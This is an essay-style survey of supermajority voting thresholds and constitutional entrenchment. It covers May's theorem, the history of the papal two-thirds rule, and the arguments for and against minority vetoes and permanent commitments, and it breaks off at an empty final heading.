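# Supermajority thresholds as a justification for entrenchment

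## What supermajority rules and entrenchment are

A supermajority rule sets the share of votes a proposal needs to pass above one half, for example at three fifths, two thirds or three quarters. Legislatures, company boards, churches and international organisations use such rules, and nearly all constitutions use them for amendments. Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law, usually by requiring a supermajority to change it.

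Suppose that 60% of a country's voters want to make a rule permanent. Is 60% enough to justify that? If not, is 67%, or 90%? An ordinary law with 60% support doesn't raise this problem, because its opponents can campaign against it and repeal it after the next election. A permanent commitment, meaning a rule or choice that no later vote could in practice undo, takes that remedy away from the 40%, from the 60% if they change their minds, and from everyone born later. The question used to belong mainly to constitutional theory, but some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now think that advanced systems could make institutions permanent in this sense.

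### Thresholds, blocking minorities and denominators

The threshold, written *q*, is the share of votes a proposal needs to pass. The status quo is the rule or state of affairs that stays in force if no proposal passes. The blocking minority is the smallest group that can stop a proposal, a little over 1 − *q* of the votes. The figures below assume that 100 people all vote. Under a simple majority, a tie is enough to block a proposal.

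| Threshold | Yes votes needed | No votes that block | Yes votes needed for each no vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | 51 | 50 | more than 1 |
| 60% | 60 | 41 | 1.5 |
| Two thirds (67%) | 67 | 34 | 2 |
| 75% | 75 | 26 | 3 |
| 90% | 90 | 11 | 9 |

The last column, *q* / (1 − *q*), rises steeply. At a 90% threshold, one opponent offsets nine supporters. Where votes carry different weights, a single member can be a blocking minority. The International Monetary Fund requires 85% for most important decisions, and the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg (2014) pointed out that the United States then held 16.75% of the votes, which gave it a veto.

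Thresholds can also be below one half, as the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule notes in The New Republic's *The Filibuster Does Not Protect Minority Interests*. In the Philippines, for example, one third of the House of Representatives can impeach an official and send the case to the Senate.

Most supermajority rules are asymmetric because the status quo wins unless the proposal reaches the threshold. They therefore lack neutrality, a condition in May's theorem on simple majority rule that requires a voting rule to treat all options alike. Under a symmetric supermajority rule, either side must reach the threshold to win, so some votes produce no decision. For example, at least ten of the twelve jurors on an English jury must agree on either conviction or acquittal, so a seven-to-five split produces no verdict.

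How hard a percentage threshold is to meet depends on its denominator, the total against which the percentage is measured. In an assembly of 100 members, suppose 70 attend and 60 vote, 40 in favour and 20 against. The proposal has a simple majority, which is more than half of the votes cast, but not an absolute majority, which is more than half of all members, or 51. It has exactly two thirds of the votes cast. It falls short of two thirds of those present (47), because abstentions then have the same effect as votes against, and of two thirds of all members (67), because absences do too. The result can also depend on a quorum, the minimum number who must take part for a vote to count. If this assembly's quorum is 60 members present, the 20 opponents can walk out, leaving 50 in the room and voiding a vote they would have lost. In a vote of all humanity, the denominator could be votes cast,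 all adults or all states, and a 67% threshold would require something different in each case.

### Four ways to pair adoption with repeal

The adoption threshold is the share of votes needed to adopt a rule, and the repeal threshold is the share needed to remove it. The two can differ, and each can be low or high.

North Dakota's constitution is easy to amend, and amendments are equally easy to reverse, because both require only a simple majority of voters. That has been the rule for over a century, according to KSJB's *North Dakota Voters Reject Measure 1, Keeping Simple Majority for Constitutional Amendments* (2026). In November 2026, the state's voters rejected a 60% threshold by 56.2% to 43.8%, according to the unofficial count in Minot Daily News' *Constitutional measures headed for defeat* (2026). South Dakotans rejected a higher threshold the same day, as Wetsch (2026) reported in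 *Citizenship voting, unclaimed property issues pass*. A 60% threshold would have mattered in South Dakota. In *Did any SD ballot issue pass by 60% in past 5 years?*, DeCock (2026) found that four of thirteen ballot measures had passed there since 2020 and that none had received more than 60% of the vote.

Tax law often makes measures hard to adopt but easy to repeal. In *Counting the Many*, her history of supermajority rule, Schwartzberg counts sixteen American states that require a supermajority to raise taxes, while a tax cut generally needs only an ordinary majority. Colorado has a similar rule for its constitution. Since 2016, a new amendment has needed 55% of the vote, but one that only deletes existing text still passes with a simple majority. Such arrangements limit the number of new rules without protecting existing ones.

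The United States Constitution makes it hard both to adopt an amendment and to repeal one. An amendment ordinarily needs the approval of two thirds of each house of Congress and then three quarters of the states, and so does any later amendment that repeals it. Prohibition met these requirements in 1919, as did its repeal in 1933.

Easy adoption with hard repeal is the pairing closest to the opening case, and Florida is an example. In 2006 its voters raised the threshold for constitutional amendments from a simple majority to 60%. The measure passed with about 58% of the vote, so it would have failed under the threshold it created. It also entrenched every earlier amendment, because a provision adopted with 51% of the vote now took 60% to remove. The North and South Dakota measures would have worked the same way.

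### Degrees of entrenchment

Entrenchment comes in degrees. An ordinary law has the least protection, because the next legislature can repeal it by majority vote. A statute that only a special majority can change is more entrenched. New Zealand's electoral law has a few such provisions, including the voting age, which Parliament can change only with the votes of three quarters of its members or after a majority vote in a referendum. The ordinary text of a constitution with a demanding amendment procedure is more entrenched still, and some constitutions give certain provisions even more protection. In India, two thirds of the members voting in each house of parliament can amend most of the constitution, but changes that affect the states or the higher courts also need the consent of half the state legislatures.

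The strongest form of entrenchment is the unamendable clause. Such clauses protect the republican form of government in France, the division of the country into federal states in Germany, and secularism in Turkey. Even a unanimous vote of every institution and every citizen could not lawfully change them, so they have no amendment threshold. Drafters have used them to preserve an existing structure, to commit a state to rights it had not previously honoured, and to secure peace between former enemies by protecting an amnesty from repeal. The standard objection is that a constitution can legitimately restrain citizens only while they have the power to change it, and an unamendable clause removes that power.

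Even so, an unamendable clause is not a permanent commitment in the sense used here. It has only legal force, and people can replace the whole constitution, including the clause, peacefully or otherwise.

Delay can also entrench a rule, with or without a higher threshold. In Finland, a constitutional amendment must wait until after a general election and then win two thirds of parliament, unless five sixths of the members agree to treat it as urgent. Schwartzberg would protect constitutions mainly through slow procedures, such as two majority votes separated in time, instead of supermajorities. Posner, in *Melissa Schwartzberg’s Counting the Many*, objects that this reintroduces the bias towards the status quo in another form. He is right that delay favours existing rules, but a majority that persists will eventually get its way under a rule of delay, while it may never do so under a two-thirds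 rule.

### Where supermajority rules came from

The earliest known supermajority rule governed a Roman court. A law of 123–122 BC set up juries to try officials for extorting money from Rome's subjects and allies. *Acilian Law on the Right to Recovery of Property Officially Extorted* (Johnson, Coleman-Norton and Bourne, 1961) is a translation of the law from fragments of a bronze tablet. If more than a third of the jurors present declined to say that the case was ready for a verdict, the presiding magistrate had to set a new date and hear it again. Jurors who declined more than twice in one case risked a fine of 10,000 sesterces. Once two thirds were ready, the magistrate removed the rest, and the verdict itself needed only a simple majority.

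Majority voting largely fell out of use from the end of the Roman Republic until the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, according to La Vie des idées (2011). The Church in that period sought unanimity, which in papal elections it took as a sign of God's will. As a result, according to McLean, Lorrey and Colomer's *Social Choice in Medieval Europe*, three twelfth-century elections helped to produce eight rival "antipopes" against nine official popes in under fifty years. Canon lawyers held that, failing unanimity, the "sounder and greater part" of the electors should prevail, but every losing faction could call itself the sounder part. A superior could settle such a dispute in a monastery or diocese, but the papacy had no superior.

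In 1179, Pope Alexander III and the Third Lateran Council decreed that when the cardinals could not fully agree on a pope, the man chosen by two thirds of them would take office. Anyone who claimed the office with less support faced excommunication. The decree, reproduced in Medieval Sourcebook's *Lateran III*, explains that other church elections could keep the older doctrine because a higher authority could resolve their disputes, but there was no higher authority to resolve a dispute over the papacy.

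McLean and his co-authors explain why a two-thirds threshold in particular would keep the peace in papal elections. To overturn a result by the same margin, the losing third would have to persuade half of the winner's supporters to switch, which was hardly worth trying. But the rule also caused delays. It was symmetric, with no status quo to fall back on, so a failed vote left the papacy vacant. One vacancy lasted a record 34 months, during which the public besieged the cardinals, took the roof off their palace and cut their food to bread and water. In 1274 the Church made confinement official, and the next election, in 1276, took a day.

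In her book chapter *Unanimity and Supermajority Rule in Eighteenth-Century France*, Schwartzberg (2013) argues that the two-thirds rule rested on an acceptance that people err, in conduct and in judgment, so no single elector should be able to hold up the rest. The decree itself is more practical. It attributes discord to "some hostile man" and otherwise deals with who can settle a dispute. The theological justification came later, when Pius II wrote after his own election in 1458 that what two thirds of the cardinals do is the work of the Holy Ghost.

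When writers in France took up the subject in the eighteenth century, other voting rules still had to be justified against unanimity. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *Voting*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), held that only the original agreement to form a society needs everyone's consent. As a rough guide for later decisions, he suggested requiring a majority closer to unanimity for more important questions and a smaller margin for more urgent ones. A decade later he applied the idea to Poland, where the *liberum veto* allowed any one deputy to halt the parliament. Rousseau's *Considerations on the Government of Poland* (1772) would have confined that veto to truly fundamental laws and required three quarters for other legislation, two thirds for questions of state, and a bare majority for elections and routine business, though he did not insist on the exact figures. He also considered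 putting a lone vetoer on trial six months later, before a court that could only sentence him to death or honour him for life.

In Schwartzberg's account, supermajority rules spread as a relaxation of unanimity. In the past two centuries or so, their main use has become the opposite one of restraining majorities that might otherwise rewrite the rules at every change of government, ignore their opponents or abuse a minority. This account fits the papacy and the French debate well, but it fits the Roman court poorly, because the court's two-thirds test was added to majority voting and did not relax unanimity. A threshold that helped a divided body reach a decision, as Alexander's two-thirds rule helped the cardinals choose each pope, is not automatically a reason to stop later bodies from deciding again.

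### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Rousseau linked the question of whether a large majority today justifies entrenching a rule to the question of whether people should need a large majority to revise it later. In his work on Poland, he argued that a political body should not be subject to irrevocable laws but may reasonably require the same formalities for repealing a law as for passing it. He called this "the only chain with which we can bind the future".

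Requiring as large a majority to repeal a rule as passed it has an appealing fairness, but it makes popular rules much harder to repeal. If a simple majority can repeal the rule that passed with 60%, just over one in six of its supporters must change sides. If repeal also takes 60%, one in three must. For a rule that passed with 90% and needs 90% to repeal, eight in nine must, and 11% of a later population could keep the rule in force against the other 89%. Under Rousseau's principle, the more popular a rule was at the start, the smaller the minority that can preserve it, and it is hard to see why the first voters' enthusiasm should give that minority such power.

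How hard a rule should be to repeal need not depend on how much support it had when it was adopted. Someone may think that constitutions should be hard to change, for the sake of stability, and not care whether the original text passed with 55% or 95%. Someone else may take 90% support as an excellent reason to adopt a rule but no reason to make it hard to repeal. Reasons for a high repeal threshold, such as the value of being able to plan around stable laws, are therefore not enough to show that a high vote justifies entrenchment.

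A permanent commitment has no repeal threshold, or in effect one above 100%, so nobody can defend it by saying that a large enough majority could still reverse it. Whatever justifies it must already be in place when people vote to adopt it.

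## May's theorem and the loss of neutrality

If a permanent commitment must already be justified when people vote to adopt it, opponents of high thresholds can ask why that vote should need more than a simple majority. Their best-known argument rests on a theorem about votes between two options. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, the mathematician Kenneth May (1952) proved that simple majority rule is the only voting rule that meets four conditions, each of which looks like a basic requirement of fairness.

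### The four conditions and the proof

Suppose a group must choose between changing a rule and keeping it. Each member votes for the change, votes against it or abstains. A voting rule turns those votes into one of three results: the change wins, the status quo wins, or the two tie. May's conditions are these:

- A result for every profile. A profile is a complete list of how everyone voted. The voting rule must give exactly one result for each possible profile, and a tie counts as a result.
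- Anonymity. If two people exchange ballots, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality. If every vote for the change becomes a vote against it, and the other way round, the result reverses too. A tie stays a tie.
- Positive responsiveness. If the change is tied or winning and one voter moves towards it, for example from abstaining to voting for it, the change wins.

An example with nine voters is enough to illustrate the proof. Anonymity means that the result depends only on how many voters are for, against and abstaining. Two profiles with the same counts differ only in who cast which ballot, so exchanging ballots turns one into the other without changing the result.

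It follows that equal counts must tie. Suppose four people vote for the change, four vote against and one abstains, and the change wins. If all eight voters switch sides, the status quo must win, by neutrality. But the counts are still four, four and one, so by anonymity the change must win again. The rule can't give both results, so the change can't win with these counts. The same reasoning rules out a win for the status quo, so the result must be a tie.

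If the abstainer in the 4 to 4 tie votes for the change, the change wins 5 to 4 by positive responsiveness. The same holds for any one-vote lead, since the counts would be equal if one supporter abstained. If the change leads by two, it would still lead by one and win if one supporter abstained, so it must also win when that supporter votes for it. Repeating the argument covers every larger lead, and by neutrality the same reasoning applies when the status quo leads. The side with more votes therefore always wins, which is simple majority rule.

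None of the four conditions follows from the other three. Casper Storm Hansen's lecture slides *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision* (2009) show this by giving, for each condition, a rule that breaks only that one. Counting one person's vote twice breaks only anonymity. Adopting both options after a tied vote breaks only the requirement of a single result. Requiring two-thirds of the vote for one side breaks only neutrality, and requiring unanimity for either side breaks only positive responsiveness.

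### A two-thirds rule in two forms

With nine voters, two thirds is six. The table compares simple majority rule with the asymmetric and symmetric forms of a two-thirds rule when nobody abstains.

| Votes for and against | Simple majority | Asymmetric two thirds | Symmetric two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–3 or more | Change | Change | Change |
| 5–4 | Change | Status quo | No decision |
| 4–5 | Status quo | Status quo | No decision |
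| 3–6 or fewer | Status quo | Status quo | Status quo |

Under the asymmetric rule, a 5–4 vote for change fails. If every ballot is reversed, the vote is 4–5 and the status quo wins again. The rule isn't neutral, because five votes are enough to keep the status quo but not to change it. It does meet the other conditions, since every profile has a result and every ballot counts equally. It also meets positive responsiveness, though the part of that condition about breaking ties never applies because the rule never produces a tie.

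The symmetric rule is neutral, because each side needs six votes, but it lacks positive responsiveness. A 4–5 vote produces no decision, and if one opponent switches sides, the resulting 5–4 vote doesn't either. The proposed change passes only if a second opponent also switches.

In *Special Majorities Rationalized* (2003), the political theorists Goodin and List kept May's other conditions but weakened positive responsiveness, requiring only that gaining votes never hurt an option. The rules that meet these conditions are exactly the symmetric ones, which range from simple majority through unanimity to a rule that never decides anything. Someone who cares only about treating options alike therefore has no reason to reject a 90% threshold, provided that it applies to both sides. May's case for simple majority over the other symmetric rules depends on the requirement that a single vote break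 a tie.

Goodin and List also proved that no neutral rule can both give minorities a veto and guarantee that the side with more votes never ties. Suppose any four of the nine voters may veto the change and any four may veto the status quo. In a 5–4 vote, the four opponents block the change and the five supporters block the status quo, so neither option wins. A group can avoid this deadlock by taking the veto from one side, which gives up neutrality, or from both sides, which restores simple majority rule.

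### The price of having no default

Critics often complain that supermajority rules have a conservative bias. As the philosopher Brian Barry put it, "It would be impossible to get the requisite majority for the status quo, either!" Goodin and List answer that the complaint applies only to the asymmetric form, in which the status quo can win with almost no support. A federation may have no single status quo to protect. If the members of the European Union have different laws on some matter, choosing one country's law as the default for all would be arbitrary.

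A symmetric rule avoids this bias, but some votes then produce no decision, and people still have to live under some arrangement in the meantime. Goodin and List quote the political scientist Douglas Rae, who challenged readers to explain to a pregnant woman how a decision on the legality of abortion could be postponed. They also describe Ukraine's 1994 parliamentary elections, in which a demanding majority requirement and low turnout left many seats unfilled. The empty seats helped the Communist Party and the old elite, who had won seats.

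They suggest two ways to settle what a symmetric vote leaves open. One is for courts to infer the logical consequences of what a large majority has already accepted. This is risky under simple majority rule. Suppose that one of three legislators accepts a goal, agrees that it requires a certain tax, and accepts the tax. A second accepts the goal but denies that it requires the tax, and rejects the tax. A third agrees that the goal requires the tax but rejects both. Two of the three accept the goal and two agree that it requires the tax, but two reject the tax. A court that inferred the tax from the first two votes would overrule the legislature.

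A threshold above two thirds removes that danger. If more than two thirds accept the goal and more than two thirds accept that it requires the tax, more than one third must accept both, and therefore the tax. That leaves fewer than two thirds who could oppose it. The threshold rises with the number of propositions, to more than three quarters for four and more than seven eighths for eight. Goodin and List therefore recommend the method only for short inferences.

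They also suggest leaving undecided questions to lower levels of government. When an American appeals court divides evenly, the lower court's judgment stands, whatever it was. Similarly, a federation that couldn't reach its threshold could let each member state decide for itself, as the US Supreme Court did with physician-assisted suicide. The question is still decided, but by people who can give reasons rather than by an automatic default.

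Neither suggestion helps much with a permanent commitment that binds everyone. A court that inferred such a commitment would make an irreversible choice on which nobody had voted, and member states can't decide separately on a matter that has to be the same everywhere. The symmetric rule may also have the same effect as the asymmetric one. If the vote is between making a rule permanent and carrying on as before, reaching no verdict means carrying on as before.

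Requiring a supermajority for either option is more useful when both options are permanent, such as adopting a rule forever or forbidding it forever. If neither option reaches the threshold, the question stays open. Goodin and List give an example with this structure, although it concerns certainty about a fact rather than votes. A state might license a mild drug if it is 90% certain that the drug works, ban it if it is 90% certain that the drug does more harm than good, and otherwise let shops sell it without official approval. The medieval cardinals had no tolerable middle outcome, because a failed vote left the Church without a pope.

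### Whether lasting rules need better support

The legal scholar Michael Rappaport accepts May's theorem but thinks it proves little. In Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*, he agrees that a three-fifths rule for new spending favours not spending, but he thinks this shows only that the rule needs a justification. In his view, special interests push spending laws through too easily, and a higher threshold offsets their influence. People who tend to overeat likewise put obstacles between themselves and food, and nobody thinks them unreasonable for treating eating and not eating differently. Rappaport argues that democracy must be justified by its results, and that an abstract idea of equality is not a good enough reason to use a worse procedure.

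Goodin and List agree with much of this. They defend the presumption of innocence in criminal trials, for instance, and put the burden of justification on whoever wants to favour one option. But they also ask that person to justify the strength of the bias. A reason to make spending harder isn't a reason to require 60% rather than 55% or 75%. The comparison with dieting is also weaker than it looks, because dieters restrain themselves and can stop when they like, whereas a constitutional threshold also restrains people who never wanted it.

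Rappaport justifies constitutional thresholds by arguing that provisions meant to last need to be better than ordinary laws, which a later majority can easily remove. *A pragmatic defense of originalism*, which he wrote with John McGinnis, gives three reasons why simple majorities would entrench badly. First, they tend to entrench divisive rules, which alienate the losers. Second, parties race to entrench their own programmes. One party might entrench low taxes just to stop the other from entrenching welfare benefits, even if both would prefer to entrench neither. Third, people expect current trends to continue, so they misjudge which rules will suit the future. Requiring a supermajority is supposed to correct for all three problems.

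The point about races is the most convincing, because it doesn't require large majorities to be wise. If neither party can entrench anything alone, neither has to act first. The point about foresight is much less convincing, because when nearly everyone wrongly expects a trend to continue, a supermajority will make the same mistake as a simple majority. The threshold will then make the mistake harder to correct.

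Double Aspect's *Not So Super Majorities* (2014), a reply on a Canadian legal blog, discusses another of McGinnis and Rappaport's arguments, that citizens who know they may be unable to change a rule later, when it applies to them, have a reason to choose one that is fair to everybody. But this incentive comes from the difficulty of repeal and would exist even if the rule needed only 51% to pass. Double Aspect objects that McGinnis and Rappaport conflate adoption with amendment, and gives Canada as an example of the two having different thresholds. Nine provinces supported the constitutional settlement of 1982, which requires all ten to agree to some kinds of amendment. Also, if a provision owes its legitimacy to broad agreement, it loses that basis when only a blocking minority keeps it in force.

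McGinnis and Rappaport also assume that the size of a majority is evidence of the quality of what it supports. Law and McGowan (2007), in *There Is Nothing Pragmatic About Originalism*, challenge this with an imaginary country of three equally populous regions. Oldland opposes slavery but wants tariffs, Southland wants slavery but opposes tariffs, and Newland opposes both, so two thirds of the population oppose each policy. Yet if Oldland wants tariffs badly enough to accept slavery, and Southland wants slavery badly enough to accept tariffs, a constitution that entrenches both will pass with two thirds of the vote. A threshold can screen out proposals with narrow support only when voters judge them one at a time, and constitutions are usually adopted as packages.

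The United States Constitution, McGinnis and Rappaport's main example, is not clear evidence for the quality claim either. They concede that its makers excluded women and African Americans. Law and McGowan add that the required nine of thirteen states did not amount to a supermajority even of those who could vote, because each state could ratify by a bare majority of its delegates. Massachusetts ratified by 187 to 168 and New York by 30 to 27. Law and McGowan calculate that, under the same formula applied to the American population of 2007, states containing less than a third of the people could have ratified with the support of less than 17% of the electorate. If the Constitution turned out well, broad popular support may not be the reason.

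The argument still supports the modest claim that rules which will be hard to remove deserve closer scrutiny than other rules, and that a supermajority threshold can provide some of that scrutiny by forcing opponents to negotiate. McGinnis and Rappaport have not shown that provisions which pass this test are generally good, and Law and McGowan are right that showing this would take factual evidence about the provisions themselves.

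### The limits of a theorem about one vote

May's theorem covers a single choice between two options. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whom Hansen quotes, pointed out that with more than two options, many rules satisfy May's conditions, including plurality voting, in which the option with the most first preferences wins. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

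This matters for permanent commitments because there are usually at least three options: adopt a rule permanently, adopt it as an ordinary law, or don't adopt it. Suppose that 30 of 100 voters like the permanent version best and the ordinary law second. Another 40 like the ordinary law best but would take the permanent version over nothing. The last 30 want no rule, but would prefer one they could repeal to a permanent one. The permanent version then beats no rule by 70 to 30, but loses to the ordinary law by the same margin. So 70% of voters can support a permanent rule over no rule even though 70% would rather not make it permanent. A two-thirds threshold wouldn't reveal this problem, but including the ordinary law on the ballot would.

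The theorem also leaves out how much people care. A ballot records only which side a voter is on, so a voter with a slight preference counts as much as one whose freedom is at stake. Law and McGowan imagine a society in which three quarters of the people are free and one quarter are slaves. If everyone can vote and the free citizens all vote to keep slavery, slavery wins under simple majority rule, even though that rule meets all of May's conditions. It would also win under a two-thirds rule.

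May's theorem describes a single vote and leaves out later ones. In *Countersupermajoritarianism*, Bloom and Tebbe (2015) use the theorem against McGinnis and Rappaport, arguing that the loss of neutrality keeps today's losers from winning later and lets past generations govern the living. McGinnis and Rappaport reply that each generation has the same chance to amend the Constitution. Bloom and Tebbe consider that chance almost worthless, because the formal procedure has become practically impossible to use. Their argument is stronger, because an equal right to attempt an amendment is worth little to a generation that inherits rules it didn't choose and can't muster the votes to change them. They are less convincing when they use the US Senate to argue that supermajority rules also breach anonymity. A two-thirds rule among equal voters is anonymous in May's sense, and the Senate would treat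 citizens unequally even under simple majority rule, because it gives small and large states the same number of votes.

Anonymity protects only those who vote, but a permanent rule would also bind many people who aren't born yet. In *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* (2024), Hohnerlein cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every generation must be free to make its own laws, and argues that people also need that freedom within their own lifetimes, as they change their minds. He concludes that broad agreement when a rule is adopted can't by itself justify putting it beyond the reach of ordinary majorities. He thinks the justification has to come from the rule's content, and finds it easier to justify entrenching democratic procedures and basic rights than cultural traditions or economic policy.

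The prospect of later votes also helps explain why losers accept majority rule. Vobruba (2006) argues in *The Limits of Legitimation* that majority rule depends on outvoted minorities accepting the result instead of leaving the group. A minority that may become the majority at the next election has a reason to stay. A permanent commitment removes that reason on the matter it covers, and if it binds all of humanity, the minority cannot leave.

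### When only one option can be undone

Neutrality is most plausible when losing would leave either side in a similar position. Whichever side loses a vote on an ordinary law can try again. With a permanent commitment, only the supporters can try again after a loss, so their opponents have to win every vote to prevent it.

Suppose that a measure would be permanent once passed, that it has an independent 10% chance of passing at each vote, and that its supporters can bring it to a vote ten times. The probability that it never passes is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so it has about a 65% chance of becoming permanent. Simple majority rule treats the two sides alike at each vote, but over the whole series it favours the side whose victory is final. A higher adoption threshold would reduce that advantage, as would a limit on how often supporters could bring the measure back. Formal models of irreversible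 choice also consider the option value of waiting until more is known.

Supporters of the measure can answer that waiting is harmful too. If a permanent ban would end a serious wrong, every failed vote prolongs it, and those who suffer in the meantime can't get the years back. This is a good reason to adopt the ban quickly but a weaker one for making it permanent, because an ordinary law could end the wrong just as soon. The argument is strong only when no reversible version is available, or when people expect a later majority to bring the wrong back.

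Irreversibility is thus a better reason for departing from neutrality than most, but it favours whichever option people can undo, and that isn't always the status quo. If a country votes on whether to save the last population of a species, rejecting the proposal is the irreversible choice, and a two-thirds requirement would make extinction more likely. Irreversibility also rarely justifies a high repeal threshold that lets 34% of voters keep a constitutional provision in force against the other 66%, because people who repeal a provision can usually enact it again.

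## Political equality, minority protection and minority veto

Most defenders of supermajority rules accept that these rules favour the status quo. They argue that this bias protects minorities, secures broad agreement, holds a society to its considered judgment and makes elections less dangerous to lose. Critics reply that the bias helps only those who already like the existing rules and discounts everyone else's judgment.

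### Which minority gets the veto

In May 2008, the California Supreme Court ruled that same-sex couples had a constitutional right to marry. That November, 52.3% of voters approved Proposition 8, a constitutional amendment that took the right away. If the amendment had needed 60% of the vote, the couples would have kept that right. Cases like this are the main reason people want thresholds, because with a threshold a narrow majority can't remove a minority's rights without winning over some of that minority's allies.

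Schwartzberg uses Proposition 8, California's 2008 ban on same-sex marriage, as an example but warns vulnerable minorities against relying on supermajority rules. A later vote supports her warning. In 2024, after federal courts had made the ban unenforceable, about 63% of Californians voted to remove it from the constitution. A two-thirds rule would have prevented the ban from passing in 2008, but if the rule had been adopted after the ban was in the constitution, it would have prevented the repeal.

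A threshold also helps only groups that are large enough to block a proposal. In *Counting the Many Interview with Melissa Schwartzberg* (Bullock and Long 2024), Schwartzberg gives the example of an Indigenous group that wants to protect its water rights. Such a group may fall far short of a third of the vote, so she would give it a veto over a limited set of decisions. Groups that can reach a third are often already powerful. Southern senators, for instance, fought civil rights bills with the filibuster, which lets a minority prevent a vote by prolonging debate.

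In Chile, the electoral system made a blocking minority even easier to assemble. Hohnerlein describes how the Pinochet dictatorship left behind a rule that electoral law could change only with four sevenths (about 57%) of both chambers. Each district elected two members, and a party list won both seats only if it received twice as many votes as the next list. With two main lists, just over a third of the vote was therefore enough to win half the seats, which was more than a minority needed to block a change. Left-wing parties that had won large majorities had to negotiate many reforms with the right, and the electoral system survived until 2015.

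Defenders of supermajority rules can answer that new laws usually threaten minorities more than old ones do. That is plausible in a country whose laws already treat minorities well, but hard to believe where they don't. As Vermeule wrote in The New Republic, the effect of supermajority rule on minorities depends on who the minority is and what the status quo is when the vote takes place.

### Broad agreement and self-binding

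Another argument is that fundamental rules should rest on agreement among all the main groups in a society, since all of them must live under those rules. Hohnerlein traces a version of it to the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who thought that requiring a minority's consent would force compromise, and that this could come closer to political freedom than simple majority rule. Negotiation also gives some weight to how much people care, because a minority with a great deal at stake can hold out against a majority with a mild preference, which it can't do when a bare majority is enough.

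Hohnerlein replies, much as Double Aspect did, that the original agreement stops justifying a rule once only a minority still supports it. A supermajority requirement also tempts parties with enough votes to entrench their own programmes while they can. Austria's grand coalitions filled the constitution with amendments that served party interests, and in Hungary a single party had enough seats to do the same.

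Defenders of entrenchment also compare it to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A people might likewise bind itself in a calm moment against later panic or hatred. But Ulysses, like the dieters in Rappaport's comparison, bound only himself, whereas entrenchment also binds others. His crew also untied him once the ship had passed the island, which a permanent commitment would not allow.

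A large majority can form out of alarm as well as calm judgment. After an attack or during an epidemic, nearly everyone may agree that something must be done at once, and a measure passed in that mood will easily meet a two-thirds threshold.

### Making politics less dangerous to lose

In *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules* (2025), Rodriguez and Weingast observe that a constitution is useless if it soon collapses. Powerful groups that feel threatened by the party in office are likely to support action outside the constitution, such as a coup. To last, a constitution must therefore limit how much anyone can lose by losing power. Because people out of power stand to lose more when government is more responsive to majorities, Rodriguez and Weingast think that even people who favour majority rule should accept some restraints on it.

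The argument that a minority veto keeps the peace favours groups that could bring down the constitution, such as generals or large landowners, and gives no reason to protect a minority too weak to cause trouble. It may still be a good argument, because poor and powerless people also suffer when a constitution collapses. But it justifies the veto only as a concession to keep the peace, so the veto should become weaker as the threat declines.

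Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025), in *When Should the Majority Rule?*, doubt that moving towards majority rule needs to do much harm. They point out that people have predicted disaster before nearly every such step. When Britain's House of Lords lost its veto over legislation in 1911, Lord Lansdowne warned that no institution would be safe, yet British democracy survived. Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden have single-chamber parliaments and are among the world's most majoritarian democracies. In 2024 each scored at least 97 out of 100 on Freedom House's index of freedom.

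Levitsky and Ziblatt suggest that other things now make defeat tolerable for the rich: less inequality, the freedom to move money abroad, and conservative parties that can win elections. If they are right, the five countries show that a democracy can be stable without strong minority vetoes, but not that a poor and deeply unequal one can. The five also have independent courts and protect civil liberties, so they provide little evidence about majority rule without any restraint.

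Schwartzberg thinks that hard-to-change laws can themselves raise the stakes. She told Bullock and Long that major legislation in the United States is now so difficult and rare that each attempt seems enormously important, and that people would have less to fear from a defeat if they could revisit it more easily. Her claim is compatible with Rodriguez and Weingast's, because people's fear of losing depends on both how much the winners can do and how long the results will last. A permanent commitment might reduce the fear of what winners can do by putting a subject beyond the reach of future governments. But it maximizes the fear of a lasting loss for anyone who opposes the commitment, which gives them a strong reason to disrupt the vote to adopt it.

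### Equal respect for judgment

Schwartzberg objects to supermajority rules mainly because they fail to show equal respect for citizens' judgment. Democrats, unlike aristocrats, believe that ordinary people are capable of political judgment. That is why they count votes one by one instead of letting a crowd shout its approval, as many ancient assemblies did. If every citizen's judgment deserves to be counted, and nobody has shown that some citizens judge better than others, then every judgment should have the same weight, whether people are judging the common good or their own interests. A two-thirds rule lets one person who prefers the status quo offset two who don't, so it gives that person's judgment more weight than either of theirs.

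Before the vote, people are equal in the sense that everyone has the same chance to join a blocking minority, but Vermeule calls this sense of equality "bloodless". In practice people usually know in advance which side a threshold will favour, and after the count they can see that the smaller number has beaten the larger. This inequality differs from that of a law giving graduates two votes, because the threshold discounts ballots for what they support rather than for who cast them, and there can be good reasons to do that.

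Schwartzberg accepts some of those reasons. In *Equality, Majority Rule, and Supermajorities* (2013), a chapter of her book, she allows that a supermajority can be valuable where one kind of mistake is especially grave, such as a jury convicting an innocent person. She makes a similar allowance for a small set of civil and political rights that protect people's capacity for critical judgment. Adopting a bad permanent commitment would also be especially grave, since nobody could correct it. Her argument therefore leaves room for a high threshold for adopting permanent commitments, even though she opposes most supermajority rules.

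For constitutional change in general, she prefers what she calls complex majoritarianism. This could include holding two majority votes some time apart and requiring majorities of the population, the states and both legislative chambers. The aim is to give people time to form judgments worth counting. Posner objects that delay is itself biased towards the status quo, and thinks there are other ways to encourage deliberation. He also notes that almost all clubs, companies and charities use supermajority rules, although nobody forces them to.

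Even if both methods favour the status quo, they stop different proposals. A measure that 55% of voters support both now and in five years passes two majority votes but fails a two-thirds vote. A measure that 80% support during a crisis and 45% support five years later passes a two-thirds vote during the crisis but fails the second majority vote. A threshold tests how widely people support a measure, and repeated votes test whether that support lasts. For a permanent commitment, lasting support seems at least as important as wide support, and the rules could require both. The practice of clubs and companies is weaker evidence here, because their members can resign or sell their shares.

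### Equality in constitutional referendums

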